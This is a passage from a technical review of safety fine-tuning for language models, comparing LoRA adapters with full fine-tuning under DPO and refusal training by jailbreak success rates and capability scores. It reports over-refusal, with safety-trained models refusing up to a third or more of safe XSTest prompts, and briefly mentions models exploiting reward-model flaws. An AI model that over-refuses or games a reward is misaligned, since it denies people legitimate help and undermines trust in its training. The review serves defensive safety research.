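| Full, mixed | 71.40 | 73.8 | 81.5 | 8.33 | 21.45 | 2.49 | 4.66 |
| LoRA, safety-only | 75.25 | 74.0 | 82.4 | 8.37 | 17.40 | 3.15 | 3.61 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, before | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.6 | 7.43 | 18.30 | 10.82 | 24.62 |
| Full, safety-only | 11.83 | 45.8 | 67.4 | 7.37 | 6.45 | 0.76 | 3.98 |
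| Full, mixed | 54.98 | 47.4 | 64.5 | 7.45 | 21.15 | 5.79 | 22.86 |
| LoRA, safety-only | 54.40 | 46.2 | 67.8 | 7.58 | 11.15 | 3.41 | 14.78 |
| **Mistral 7B v0.3**, before | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 6.55 | 56.70 | 60.55 | 43.14 |
| Full, safety-only | 0.16 | 0.6 | 21.7 | 2.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Full, mixed | 53.04 | 11.4 | 38.7 | 6.19 | 37.20 | 5.84 | 8.96 |
| LoRA, safety-only | 55.12 | 11.8 | 38.5 | 6.53 | 40.00 | 18.91 | 24.84 |

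DPO with LoRA barely changed the models' capabilities. Only Mistral lost a full point or more on MMLU, MATH-500 or HumanEval, dropping 1.7 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval. LoRA improved safety, but less than full fine-tuning did. On WildJailbreak, its gain was 69 percent of the full fine-tuning gain for the larger Qwen model, 60 percent for Llama, 44 percent for the smaller Qwen and 29 percent for Mistral.

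Capability losses from full fine-tuning varied much more. The smaller Qwen model lost 4.8 points on MATH-500 but almost nothing on MMLU. The larger Qwen model's MATH-500 score held up, but it lost 6.7 points on MMLU and 11 on HumanEval. Llama's MMLU score collapsed while its other scores barely fell, and Mistral lost nearly all of its measured capability. Each row is a single training run, and a 4.8-point drop on MATH-500 is 24 problems, which could be due to chance. The consistent direction of the results across models is better evidence than any single score.

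### Can an adapter replace the general data?

Developers who use full fine-tuning usually mix in general data to protect a model's other abilities. In the mixed runs, however, the general pairs raised the WildJailbreak attack success rate well above the safety-only level for all four models. Llama's rate ended up at 21.15 percent, higher than before any safety training. The general pairs outnumbered the safety pairs three to one, which may have weakened the effect of the safety data.

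LoRA on safety data alone is therefore a practical alternative to full fine-tuning on mixed data. It needs a quarter of the examples, and the developer does not have to search for a good mixture.

On Llama, the adapter was clearly better than full fine-tuning. It was safer on all three jailbreak tests, by as much as 10 points, and scored 3.3 points higher on HumanEval, with little difference on the other tests. On the larger Qwen model, the adapter did better on six of the seven tests and was only 0.7 points worse on SG-Bench.

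On the smaller Qwen model, the adapter and full fine-tuning performed about equally overall. They were equally safe on WildJailbreak. The adapter was four to five points less safe on the other two jailbreak tests, but it scored 2.4 points higher in mathematics.

On Mistral, the adapter had similar or slightly better capability scores than the mixed model but was more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Attacks from SG-Bench succeeded 18.9 percent of the time against the adapter, compared with 5.8 percent against the mixed model. For attacks from SaladBench, the rates were 24.8 and 9.0 percent.

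This comparison changes both the training method and the data, so it shows which of the two recipes worked better but not how much of the difference is due to the adapter. A LoRA run on the mixed data would have helped separate the two effects. It might have preserved slightly more capability, or it might have lost most of the safety gain, as full fine-tuning did on Llama.

### Refusal training did better than DPO

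The best results in the study came from refusal training with LoRA, and Mou and colleagues mark it as the best trade-off for all three of the 7B and 8B models. These are the refusal-training runs:

| Model and refusal-training run | WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, full, safety-only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| Full, mixed | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.9 |
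| LoRA, safety-only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, full, safety-only | 0.10 | 7.07 | 45.18 | 59.4 | 71.6 |
| Full, mixed | 14.50 | 7.24 | 74.68 | 65.4 | 81.2 |
| LoRA, safety-only | 6.10 | 7.97 | 73.25 | 71.0 | 80.4 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B**, full, safety-only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| Full, mixed | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
| LoRA, safety-only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
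| **Mistral 7B v0.3**, full, safety-only | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| Full, mixed | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 39.9 |
| LoRA, safety-only | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.2 |

With refusal training, the adapter successfully replaced the general data. For all four models, including Mistral, it was safer than training with general data on all three jailbreak tests and scored higher on MT-Bench. On the smaller Qwen model, it did better on all seven tests. General data barely helped that model's mathematics score, which was 71.2 percent before training, 60.4 after training without general data, and 61.4 with it. Training with general data gave higher MMLU scores for three of the four models, though by only 1.4 and 2.1 points for two of them.

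Refusal training with LoRA cut attack success on WildJailbreak by 11 to 33 points more than DPO with LoRA did. It also scored 0.1 to 0.4 points lower on MT-Bench, 0.7 to 2.0 points lower on MMLU, and up to 3 points lower in mathematics. Both adapters belong on the frontier because the DPO version is slightly more capable, but most developers would accept that loss of capability for the added safety. On Llama, the refusal-trained adapter was also safer than full fine-tuning with DPO on all three tests. Its attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 0.45 percent, compared with 6.45 percent for full fine-tuning.

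However, the comparison may favor refusal training. With full fine-tuning, refusal training made three passes over the data and DPO made one, and the adapters may have followed the same schedule.

A second problem is that Mou and colleagues ran no test for over-refusal, which is where refusal training is most likely to do harm. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, did run one. They trained LoRA adapters with both methods on three models, without any full fine-tuning. HarmBench measures attack success, the XSTest column gives the share of safe prompts refused, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems:

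| Model and LoRA run | HarmBench | XSTest refusals | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 50.3% | 0.8% | 50.3% | 65.4% |
| Refusal training | 17.0% | 18.8% | 45.8% | 63.8% |
| DPO | 17.0% | 2.8% | 49.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 34.0% | 5.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training | 0.6% | 28.4% | 80.5% | 71.9% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 34.8% | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, before | 39.6% | 0.8% | 33.4% | 53.7% |
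| Refusal training | 0.6% | 7.6% | 30.6% | 53.3% |
| DPO | 16.4% | 4.8% | 34.8% | 53.6% |

DPO preserved capability better than refusal training on all three models, which agrees with Mou and colleagues' findings. But refusal training was safer only on Mistral. On Llama the two methods were equally safe, and DPO caused far less over-refusal. The methods used different datasets, so the results do not isolate the effect of the training objective.

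An adapter can leave a model's knowledge and reasoning intact and still make it less helpful, so capability tests can miss the harm. The Qwen model trained with DPO gained 3.7 points in mathematics and its MMLU score hardly changed, yet it refused more than a third of the safe prompts in XSTest. Mou and colleagues' LoRA runs could have the same problem despite their near-perfect capability scores, although their stable MT-Bench scores suggest that ordinary dialogue did not get worse.

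### What does an MMLU score of 0.16 percent mean?

The largest gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning come from sharp drops in MMLU scores. After full fine-tuning by DPO on safety data, Mistral answered 0.16 percent of questions correctly (about 22 of 14,042), and Llama answered 11.83 percent correctly. Both scores are far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain them.

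The scoring rule can probably explain Llama's lower score. Mou and colleagues asked for a letter from A to D and counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter. Refusals therefore scored zero, as did explanations that gave the right option only at the end. If Llama was still as accurate as before when it began with a letter, its score implies that it began with one on only about 22 percent of the questions.

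Llama's other scores fit this explanation. Its mathematics score was 45.8 percent both before and after DPO, while MT-Bench fell by 0.06 and HumanEval by 1.2 points. Training seems unlikely to erase most of what a model knows about law, history and computer science but leave competition mathematics untouched. The over-refusal that the researchers saw in these models also fits. However, some of the errors may be genuine, because the researchers also print one multiple-choice question on which the DPO-trained Llama model both ignored the required format and got the answer wrong.

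The most telling case is Mistral after full fine-tuning by refusal training. It scored 6.25 percent on MMLU and 0.4 on MATH-500 but still wrote working programs almost as often as before, with a HumanEval score of 39.0 compared with 40.2. A badly damaged model could not do that, so the low scores probably reflect refusals. The model may not have refused to complete programs because a half-written program looks nothing like the prompts in SafeEdit. After DPO, Mistral also lost nearly half its HumanEval score, and its dialogue score fell to 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 10, so refusal may not be the only problem in that case.

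Adding 12,000 general helpful pairs to the DPO data prevented the collapse, with Llama scoring 54.98 on MMLU and Mistral 53.04. These pairs are chat conversations, not exam material, and probably worked by showing the model that it should answer most requests. Mixed refusal training raised Llama's score 9 points above the original model's. The original score probably understated the model's ability, because the model did not always begin its response with the answer letter.

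The collapse is a real loss of helpfulness, because refusing an exam question helps a user no more than answering it wrongly. But it is weak evidence of whether LoRA protects knowledge. Excluding the collapsed models, LoRA's advantage in the DPO runs is about 5 points in mathematics on one Qwen model, and about 6 points on MMLU and 12 on HumanEval on the other. In the refusal-training runs it is larger, at 10 to 13 points in mathematics on the two Qwen models and Llama.

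Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, found a similar pattern using supervised safety training. They trained on 11,532 safe responses from HH-RLHF's red-teaming data (conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers), with one general example for every four safe ones:

| Supervised safety training | Safe responses, full | Safe responses, LoRA | Capability, full | Capability, LoRA |
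|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 89.2% | 87.6% | 0.321 | 0.362 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.2% | 92.4% | 0.313 | 0.350 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 92.0% | 0.339 | 0.652 |

The two methods were about equally safe on this test, which resembles the training data. On harmful instructions from a different source, LoRA's responses were more harmful for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.30 on a five-point scale. LoRA also had the higher capability score with all three models. The same doubt applies to the very large capability gap on Llama. The score covers two tests with four options per question and two tests with two. If it is a plain average, guessing would earn about 0.375, and the fully fine-tuned Llama model scored less than that.

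LoRA does not have to produce a weaker safety result. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a different kind of safety training, designed so that disabling a single refusal mechanism is not enough for a jailbreak to succeed.

A 2026 paper reports that rank-128 adapters, with about 5 percent of the model's parameters, came within roughly 0.6 points of full fine-tuning on both attack success and accuracy for Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B.

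### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can badly hurt their reasoning performance. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) named this loss the "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. The broader term "alignment tax" goes back to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

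Huang and colleagues took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and applied refusal training with full fine-tuning. They made five passes over 1,000 examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long chains of thought. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer:

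| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but it did worse on all three tests than the Qwen model had before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful prompts. Two other 32B reasoning models lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal.

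Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether full fine-tuning was the cause. They repeated the DirectRefusal training on three smaller reasoning models (7, 8 and 14 billion parameters) that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. They used only refusal training, not DPO. Their adapter had a rank of just 1 and changed only the MLP layers, which process each word's internal representation separately.

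They trained the adapters for ten passes and the full models for five, testing each model after every pass, so each method produced a series of points on a plot of reasoning against safety. This is closer to a comparison of trade-off frontiers than the single runs of Mou and colleagues, because it shows whether stopping earlier would have preserved the fully fine-tuned model's reasoning.

In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level on AIME, GPQA and two programming tests. The 14B model lost a little on programming and the 8B model a little on AIME, while the 7B model improved slightly. The paper plots the scores but doesn't tabulate them, so the gaps are hard to state precisely. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that LoRA gives weaker safety than full fine-tuning, although it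 found the two about equally safe.

Part of the measured capability loss in these experiments again came from refusals. The standard software for the programming tests starts each answer for the model with a line announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this line because it made the fully fine-tuned model write code when it would otherwise often have refused, and because it made the original reasoning model skip its chain of thought. They suspect that the line explains why an earlier study found the opposite ranking, with high programming scores after full fine-tuning and low ones for the original model.

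The safety tests favor LoRA because they used plain harmful questions and no jailbreaks. In Mou and colleagues' refusal-training runs, LoRA fell short mainly on WildJailbreak, where three of the four adapters let through 6 to 8 percent of attacks. On the two easier jailbreak tests, none let through more than 1.3 percent. A rank-1 adapter might show a similar weakness if tested on harder jailbreaks.

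Xue and Mirzasoleiman also did not measure over-refusal, which can be severe in these models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two safety-trained versions of the same 7B model refused 41.2 and 36.4 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 1.6 percent for the original. Those versions used other safety methods, so the figures do not predict how the LoRA version would behave, but they do show that tests of mathematics, science and code can miss over-refusal.

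### A failure on a small instruction-tuned model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also gave safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and found that LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and usefulness. They conclude that LoRA suits reasoning models but works less well on instruction-tuned ones, and they offer a theory in which complex abilities such as reasoning are better protected.

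This claim, if applied to instruction-tuned models in general, conflicts with the results of Mou and colleagues, who succeeded with four such models. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

Model size is the obvious possible explanation, since the failed model is less than a quarter as large as any that Mou and colleagues used. A small model may have less capacity to learn refusals without disrupting its other abilities. But adapters did not clearly work better on larger models between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and neither paper varies size below 7 billion while keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed.

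The benchmarks differ too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call theirs instruction-following tasks, but COPA tests whether a model can pick the more likely cause or effect from two options, MultiRC tests reading comprehension, and CB tests whether a model can tell if a passage's author is committed to a claim. All three require short answers in a fixed format, so a change in how the model phrases its answers could look like lost ability. MMLU has the same weakness, but Mou and colleagues' adapters showed small losses on it.

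Separate evidence suggests that instruction following is easily damaged. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. *HARC* (2026) reports that plain supervised safety training with LoRA cut IFEval scores from 0.69 to between 0.46 and 0.58 on Llama and Qwen models. Mou and colleagues did not run IFEval, so they could have missed similar damage from their adapters.

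Training settings may matter most. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 in all their experiments, five times the rate that Mou and colleagues used for LoRA. If the small model also had Xue and Mirzasoleiman's usual adapter (α = 16, rank 1), the layer multiplied BA by 16, compared with 2 for Mou and colleagues' usual setting (α = 16, rank 8). The refusals could be another cause. If the small model was trained on DirectRefusal, its training examples repeated the same curt pattern, whereas the safe responses in SafeEdit came from GPT-4 and answer each request individually. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, changing the safety data reduced the average reasoning loss from 31 points to 7.

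One failed model is weak evidence against using adapters on instruction-tuned models in general, but it is a good reason to test small models carefully. Training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with Mou and colleagues' data and settings would show whether it failed because of its size.

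## Is capability saved by the adapter, or by learning less?

When Mou and colleagues used DPO on safety data alone, their adapters kept more capability than full fine-tuning did but gained less safety. The adapters may simply have learned less, in which case stopping full fine-tuning earlier would give the same result. Or the low-rank limit may improve the tradeoff, so that an adapted model loses less capability than a fully fine-tuned model that is equally safe.

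Suppose a developer saves copies of a model during full fine-tuning. The attack success rate falls from 40 percent to 30, 20 and then 10, while a capability score falls from 70 to 69.5, 68 and then 62. An adapter that ends at 30 percent and 69.5 preserves far more capability than the finished model, but one of the saved copies is just as good. If the adapter ends at 10 percent and 68, no saved copy matches it on both measures, so it improves the tradeoff between safety and capability.

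The answer matters most to developers with enough memory for full fine-tuning. If adapters preserve capability only by learning less, full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would give the same trade-off between alignment and capability, and the adapter's only advantage would be that it needs less memory. If adapters give a better trade-off, they are worth using even when developers could train every weight.

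### Comparing models that learned the same amount

A fair test compares the capability of adapter-trained and fully fine-tuned models at equal safety. This takes many runs per method, with different learning rates and training lengths, because each run gives only one combination of safety and capability.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this for a different pair of methods, SFT and reinforcement learning, in *RL's Razor*. From a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they trained dozens of models on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They plotted accuracy on the new task against scores on unrelated tests and drew a frontier for each method. At the same accuracy on the new task, the SFT models had forgotten much more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

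Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was drift, meaning how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the starting model. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, using the log-ratio Δ from the DPO loss, it is:

$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Delta(y)\right]$$

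To estimate this drift, a developer samples responses from the starting model and calculates how much less probable training has made them. If training has halved the probability of every sampled response, the estimate is 0.69 nats. Hugging Face's DPO trainer logs β times Δ for the chosen and rejected responses, but those responses are taken from the dataset rather than sampled from the starting model, so the logged values do not measure this drift.

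In a small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to sort handwritten digits into even and odd, and measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. Drift explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. They also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least drift, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language models, the relationship was weaker but still strong (R² = 0.71, compared with 0.96).

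The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 in the digit experiment, so a large change does not necessarily mean that a model has learned or forgotten a lot. This helps explain an odd result from Mou and colleagues, whose adapters preserved more capability than full fine-tuning even though they changed the weights more in most layers.

If drift also determines forgetting in adapters, a low rank protects other abilities only to the extent that it lets the model become equally safe with less drift. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this, but they did test SimPO, a method related to DPO that trains on fixed pairs without a reference model. Its trade-off resembled that of SFT.

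A survey, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), describes earlier work in which instruction tuning with LoRA shifted the model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did. The fully fine-tuned models also fitted the instruction data more closely, so the smaller shift with LoRA could just mean that the adapters learned less.

### Adapters without a drift penalty

If adapters limit drift by themselves, training methods that normally need an explicit penalty on drift might work without one. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, tested this with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time. The penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, for instance by producing strange text that scores well.

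Sun and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on LLaMA 7B and had a group of language models compare the adapted model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The adapted model won 47.5 percent of comparisons with the usual penalty and 48.2 percent without it. Each figure is an average over three runs, with a standard error of 0.2 points or less. They suggest that LoRA itself restrains the model, because most of the original weights stay unchanged.

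This explanation is plausible, but the experiment lacks a necessary control. Sun and colleagues did not have enough GPUs to run full fine-tuning without the penalty, a test they call critical to checking their hypothesis. Training lasted only 100 steps, and full fine-tuning might also have preserved capability in that time. The comparison also relies on win rates, which can stay high while a model drifts.

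This experiment has no direct equivalent in DPO. Setting β to zero would make the loss 0.693 for every pair, whatever probabilities the model assigned, so the model would learn nothing.

### Less learning and less forgetting on code and mathematics

The best-known evidence on adapters and forgetting comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B, now a very old model, on either code or mathematics, using SFT on question-and-answer pairs in some runs and continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text in others. They swept the learning rate for each method and measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science.

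At the ranks developers normally use, adapters learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. After four passes of SFT on code, a rank-16 adapter solved 35.8 percent of HumanEval problems and a rank-64 adapter solved 41.7 percent, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7 percent. Full fine-tuning also reduced the average score on the three tests of earlier abilities to 0.414, compared with 0.509 for the rank-64 adapter. These results alone could mean that adapters forget less only because they learn less.

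Biderman and colleagues also plotted learning against forgetting, and whether LoRA gave a better tradeoff than full fine-tuning depended on the data. For SFT on code, a rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. For SFT on mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better tradeoff. In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA at any HumanEval score both could reach, but it also reached higher scores. In continued pretraining on mathematics, the two curves roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning learned more without forgetting more.

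An adapter can therefore offer a better trade-off than full fine-tuning, but does not always. Safety training might resemble either case. Biderman and colleagues did not study refusals or preference pairs.

### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested whether adapters forget less than full fine-tuning even when both learn the same amount. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, on six tasks. The two methods reached equivalent accuracy on all six, but full fine-tuning caused more forgetting every time, so less learning cannot explain the difference.

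However, some adapters caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning did. To find out why, Shuttleworth and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions called singular vectors, each with a singular value that gives its strength. Full fine-tuning changed the strongest directions only slightly, while LoRA often added strong new directions that resembled none of the original ones. The researchers call these new directions intruder dimensions.

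A singular vector of the trained matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below some threshold ε. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A vector can be unlike all of the originals even though together they span the whole space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector spread evenly over all the original directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

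Shuttleworth and colleagues then reduced the singular values of the intruders in trained models. This made the models much better at predicting their pretraining text and barely reduced their performance on the new task. This is good evidence that intruders cause forgetting.

The choice of α and learning rate affected how much an adapted model forgot, even when accuracy on the new task was nearly identical. For each setting, the models that generalized best had the fewest intruder dimensions. A developer who raises an adapter's learning rate to make a model safer may therefore lose some of the adapter's protection against forgetting.

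Intruder dimensions also built up when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained one model on several tasks in turn, and the LoRA models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks. This is a concern for the plan to train a new safety patch after every round of attacks. In a three-round test by Mou and colleagues, LoRA with refusal training lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.8 points, but a product in use for years would need many more rounds.

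### How much higher should the adapter's learning rate be?

An adapter trained with too low a learning rate will learn less and forget less, whatever its rank. Thinking Machines Lab tried to avoid this problem by sweeping the learning rate for every condition. It trained Llama and Qwen models by SFT on instructions and reasoning problems, with adapter ranks from 1 to 512. When each method used its best learning rate, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly identical learning curves.

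The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to sweeps of 14 models gave a multiplier of 9.8. The researchers do not have a good theoretical explanation for this value, but they can explain why runs under roughly 100 steps seem to need a higher multiplier, about 15. The matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first. Their effect grows as B grows, so LoRA learns slowly at first and then speeds up.

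According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people who switch to LoRA often mistakenly keep their old learning rate. An adapter trained this way would appear to preserve capability very well.

The tenfold rule is only approximate. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a median ratio of about 33 in both model families it tested, although the loss changed little over a wide range of learning rates. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) describes LoRA set-ups whose best learning rate carries over to full fine-tuning.

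*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* also suggests that well-tuned adapters learn slightly less. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA's loss on held-out text in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement. In Mou and colleagues' DPO runs, LoRA achieved only 29 to 69 percent of full fine-tuning's safety gain on WildJailbreak. Loss and attack success are measured on different scales, but a shortfall that large suggests something other than LoRA's ordinary limits was involved.

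In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models of 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using up to 15 random seeds per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points more accurate than LoRA. On one of their two models, they then used the same search to choose each method's learning rate, and the two methods were equivalent within a margin set in advance. Labeling prompts is much simpler than answering them safely, but the result shows that the learning rate alone can create a gap between adapters and full fine-tuning.

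None of this work measures how much capability well-tuned adapters preserve after safety training. Thinking Machines Lab showed that adapters can learn as much as full fine-tuning, but did not test whether they forget less when they learn as much.

### Can a small adapter hold what DPO teaches?

Adapters could also learn less because they have too few weights to store what training teaches. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this should not happen in reinforcement learning with policy gradient methods, which include PPO, because each response the model writes receives a score that carries only about one bit of information. In the lab's experiment on mathematics, 10,000 problems with 32 responses each gave at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, or about 6 million bits for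 this adapter. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning, which is consistent with the lab's argument.

The lab did not study DPO. It is tempting to apply the same argument, since a label saying which of two responses is better carries at most one bit. The 4,050 pairs in SafeEdit's training set would then contain 4,050 bits, a trivial amount for any adapter. But the argument assumes that the model wrote the responses itself, so that only the score contains information about what the developer wants. In ordinary DPO, the responses come from a dataset, and their wording affects the update too:

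$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\, w\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

Here w is the factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to order the pair. The label determines which response gets the plus sign, and everything else inside the brackets depends on the two texts. An adapter trained on SafeEdit can therefore learn how GPT-4 phrases a safe answer as well as the general preference for safety.

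The amount of training text gives a rough upper limit on how much an adapter needs to store. Memorizing a language model dataset typically takes about 1 bit per token, based on the typical loss. If each response had 200 tokens, the SafeEdit pairs would contain about 1.6 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on an 8B model could hold about 6 million bits, and a rank-8 adapter about 48 million, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why Mou and colleagues' DPO adapters were less safe. A set of 160,000 pairs of the same length would contain 64 million bits, more than the rank-8 adapter could hold, but learning to refuse does not require memorizing every word.

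Feng and Yang's GPT-2 experiment on matching questions comes closer to the one-bit case, because each response was only a label. Full fine-tuning still did better than LoRA, with 90.05 percent accuracy compared with 88.48 percent.

The adapter was already 2.2 points behind after the SFT stage, and DPO then narrowed the gap. A higher learning rate might have helped the adapter gain more from DPO. Feng and Yang chose a DPO rate of 0.000005 by testing fully fine-tuned models, and say they used it in all later DPO experiments. The tenfold rule would suggest 0.00005 for the adapter. They didn't measure drift or forgetting, so their results can show only which method learned more.

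### Were the safety adapters undertrained?

Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, which is the tenfold ratio. They say that "extensive experiments" showed forgetting when the full fine-tuning rate was too high and slow progress when the LoRA rate was too low, but they do not publish a sweep. Even with a tenfold ratio, both rates could be too high or too low for their methods.

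There are two reasons to suspect that the adapters needed a higher learning rate. First, the runs were short. With 64 pairs per step, one pass over the data takes 64 steps, short enough for the suggested multiplier of 15. Second, Mou and colleagues used α = 16, while Thinking Machines Lab measured its tenfold ratio with α = 32. The size of an adapter's first updates is proportional to α times the learning rate, and doesn't depend on the rank, because the layer divides by r. Halving α therefore halves the first updates, so early in training these adapters moved as if their learning rate were only five times the full fine-tuning rate.

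Other developers do not agree on a rate for DPO with LoRA. The guide from Hugging Face suggests about 0.00001, the same as Mou and colleagues. The developers of Hermes 3, a family of open chat models, used 0.000003, according to the *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024). *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) used only 0.0000005. Thakkar and colleagues used 0.00005. The last column compares the size of the first updates, assuming that the optimizers behave alike and that the random numbers in A start at a similar scale:

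| DPO with LoRA | Learning rate | α | First updates relative to Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakkar and colleagues | 0.00005 | 32 | 10 |
| Mou and colleagues | 0.00001 | 16 | 1 |
| *Hermes 3 Technical Report* | 0.000003 | 16 | 0.3 |
| *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* | 0.0000005 | 32 | 0.1 |

The first updates differ by a factor of 100, so it is hard to identify a normal setting. Low learning rates could lead developers to underestimate DPO. The Hermes team saw moderate gains from DPO on its 8B model but negligible gains on the larger models, so it released the larger ones without DPO. An undertrained adapter may explain the negligible gains, but so could the preference data.

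### The same models at equal safety

Another experiment by Mou and colleagues makes a rough comparison at equal safety possible. They divided the 15 kinds of attack in SafeEdit into three groups and added one group at each of three stages. They did this for full fine-tuning with DPO and for LoRA with refusal training, testing the models after every stage. The intermediate models provide the missing points on the curve. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, ordered by safety:

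| Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.30% | 54.48% |
| Full DPO, stage 1 | 12.30% | 53.26% |
| LoRA DPO, single run | 11.15% | 54.40% |
| Full DPO, stage 2 | 10.70% | 52.87% |
| Full DPO, stage 3 | 8.65% | 44.65% |
| Full DPO, single run | 6.45% | 11.83% |
| LoRA refusal training, stage 3 | 1.50% | 53.70% |
| LoRA refusal training, single run | 0.45% | 53.49% |
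| Full refusal training, single run | 0.05% | 9.34% |

In the single DPO runs, LoRA scored almost 43 points higher than full fine-tuning on MMLU. Its lead was only 1.5 points over the second stage of full fine-tuning, which was about as safe as LoRA. Nearly all of the larger gap came from comparing models with different levels of safety.

With full fine-tuning, MMLU scores barely changed until the attack success rate reached about 11 percent, and then they collapsed, probably because the model began refusing questions or ignoring the answer format. The DPO adapter stopped just before that point. Training it harder might have caused the same collapse, but no run tested this.

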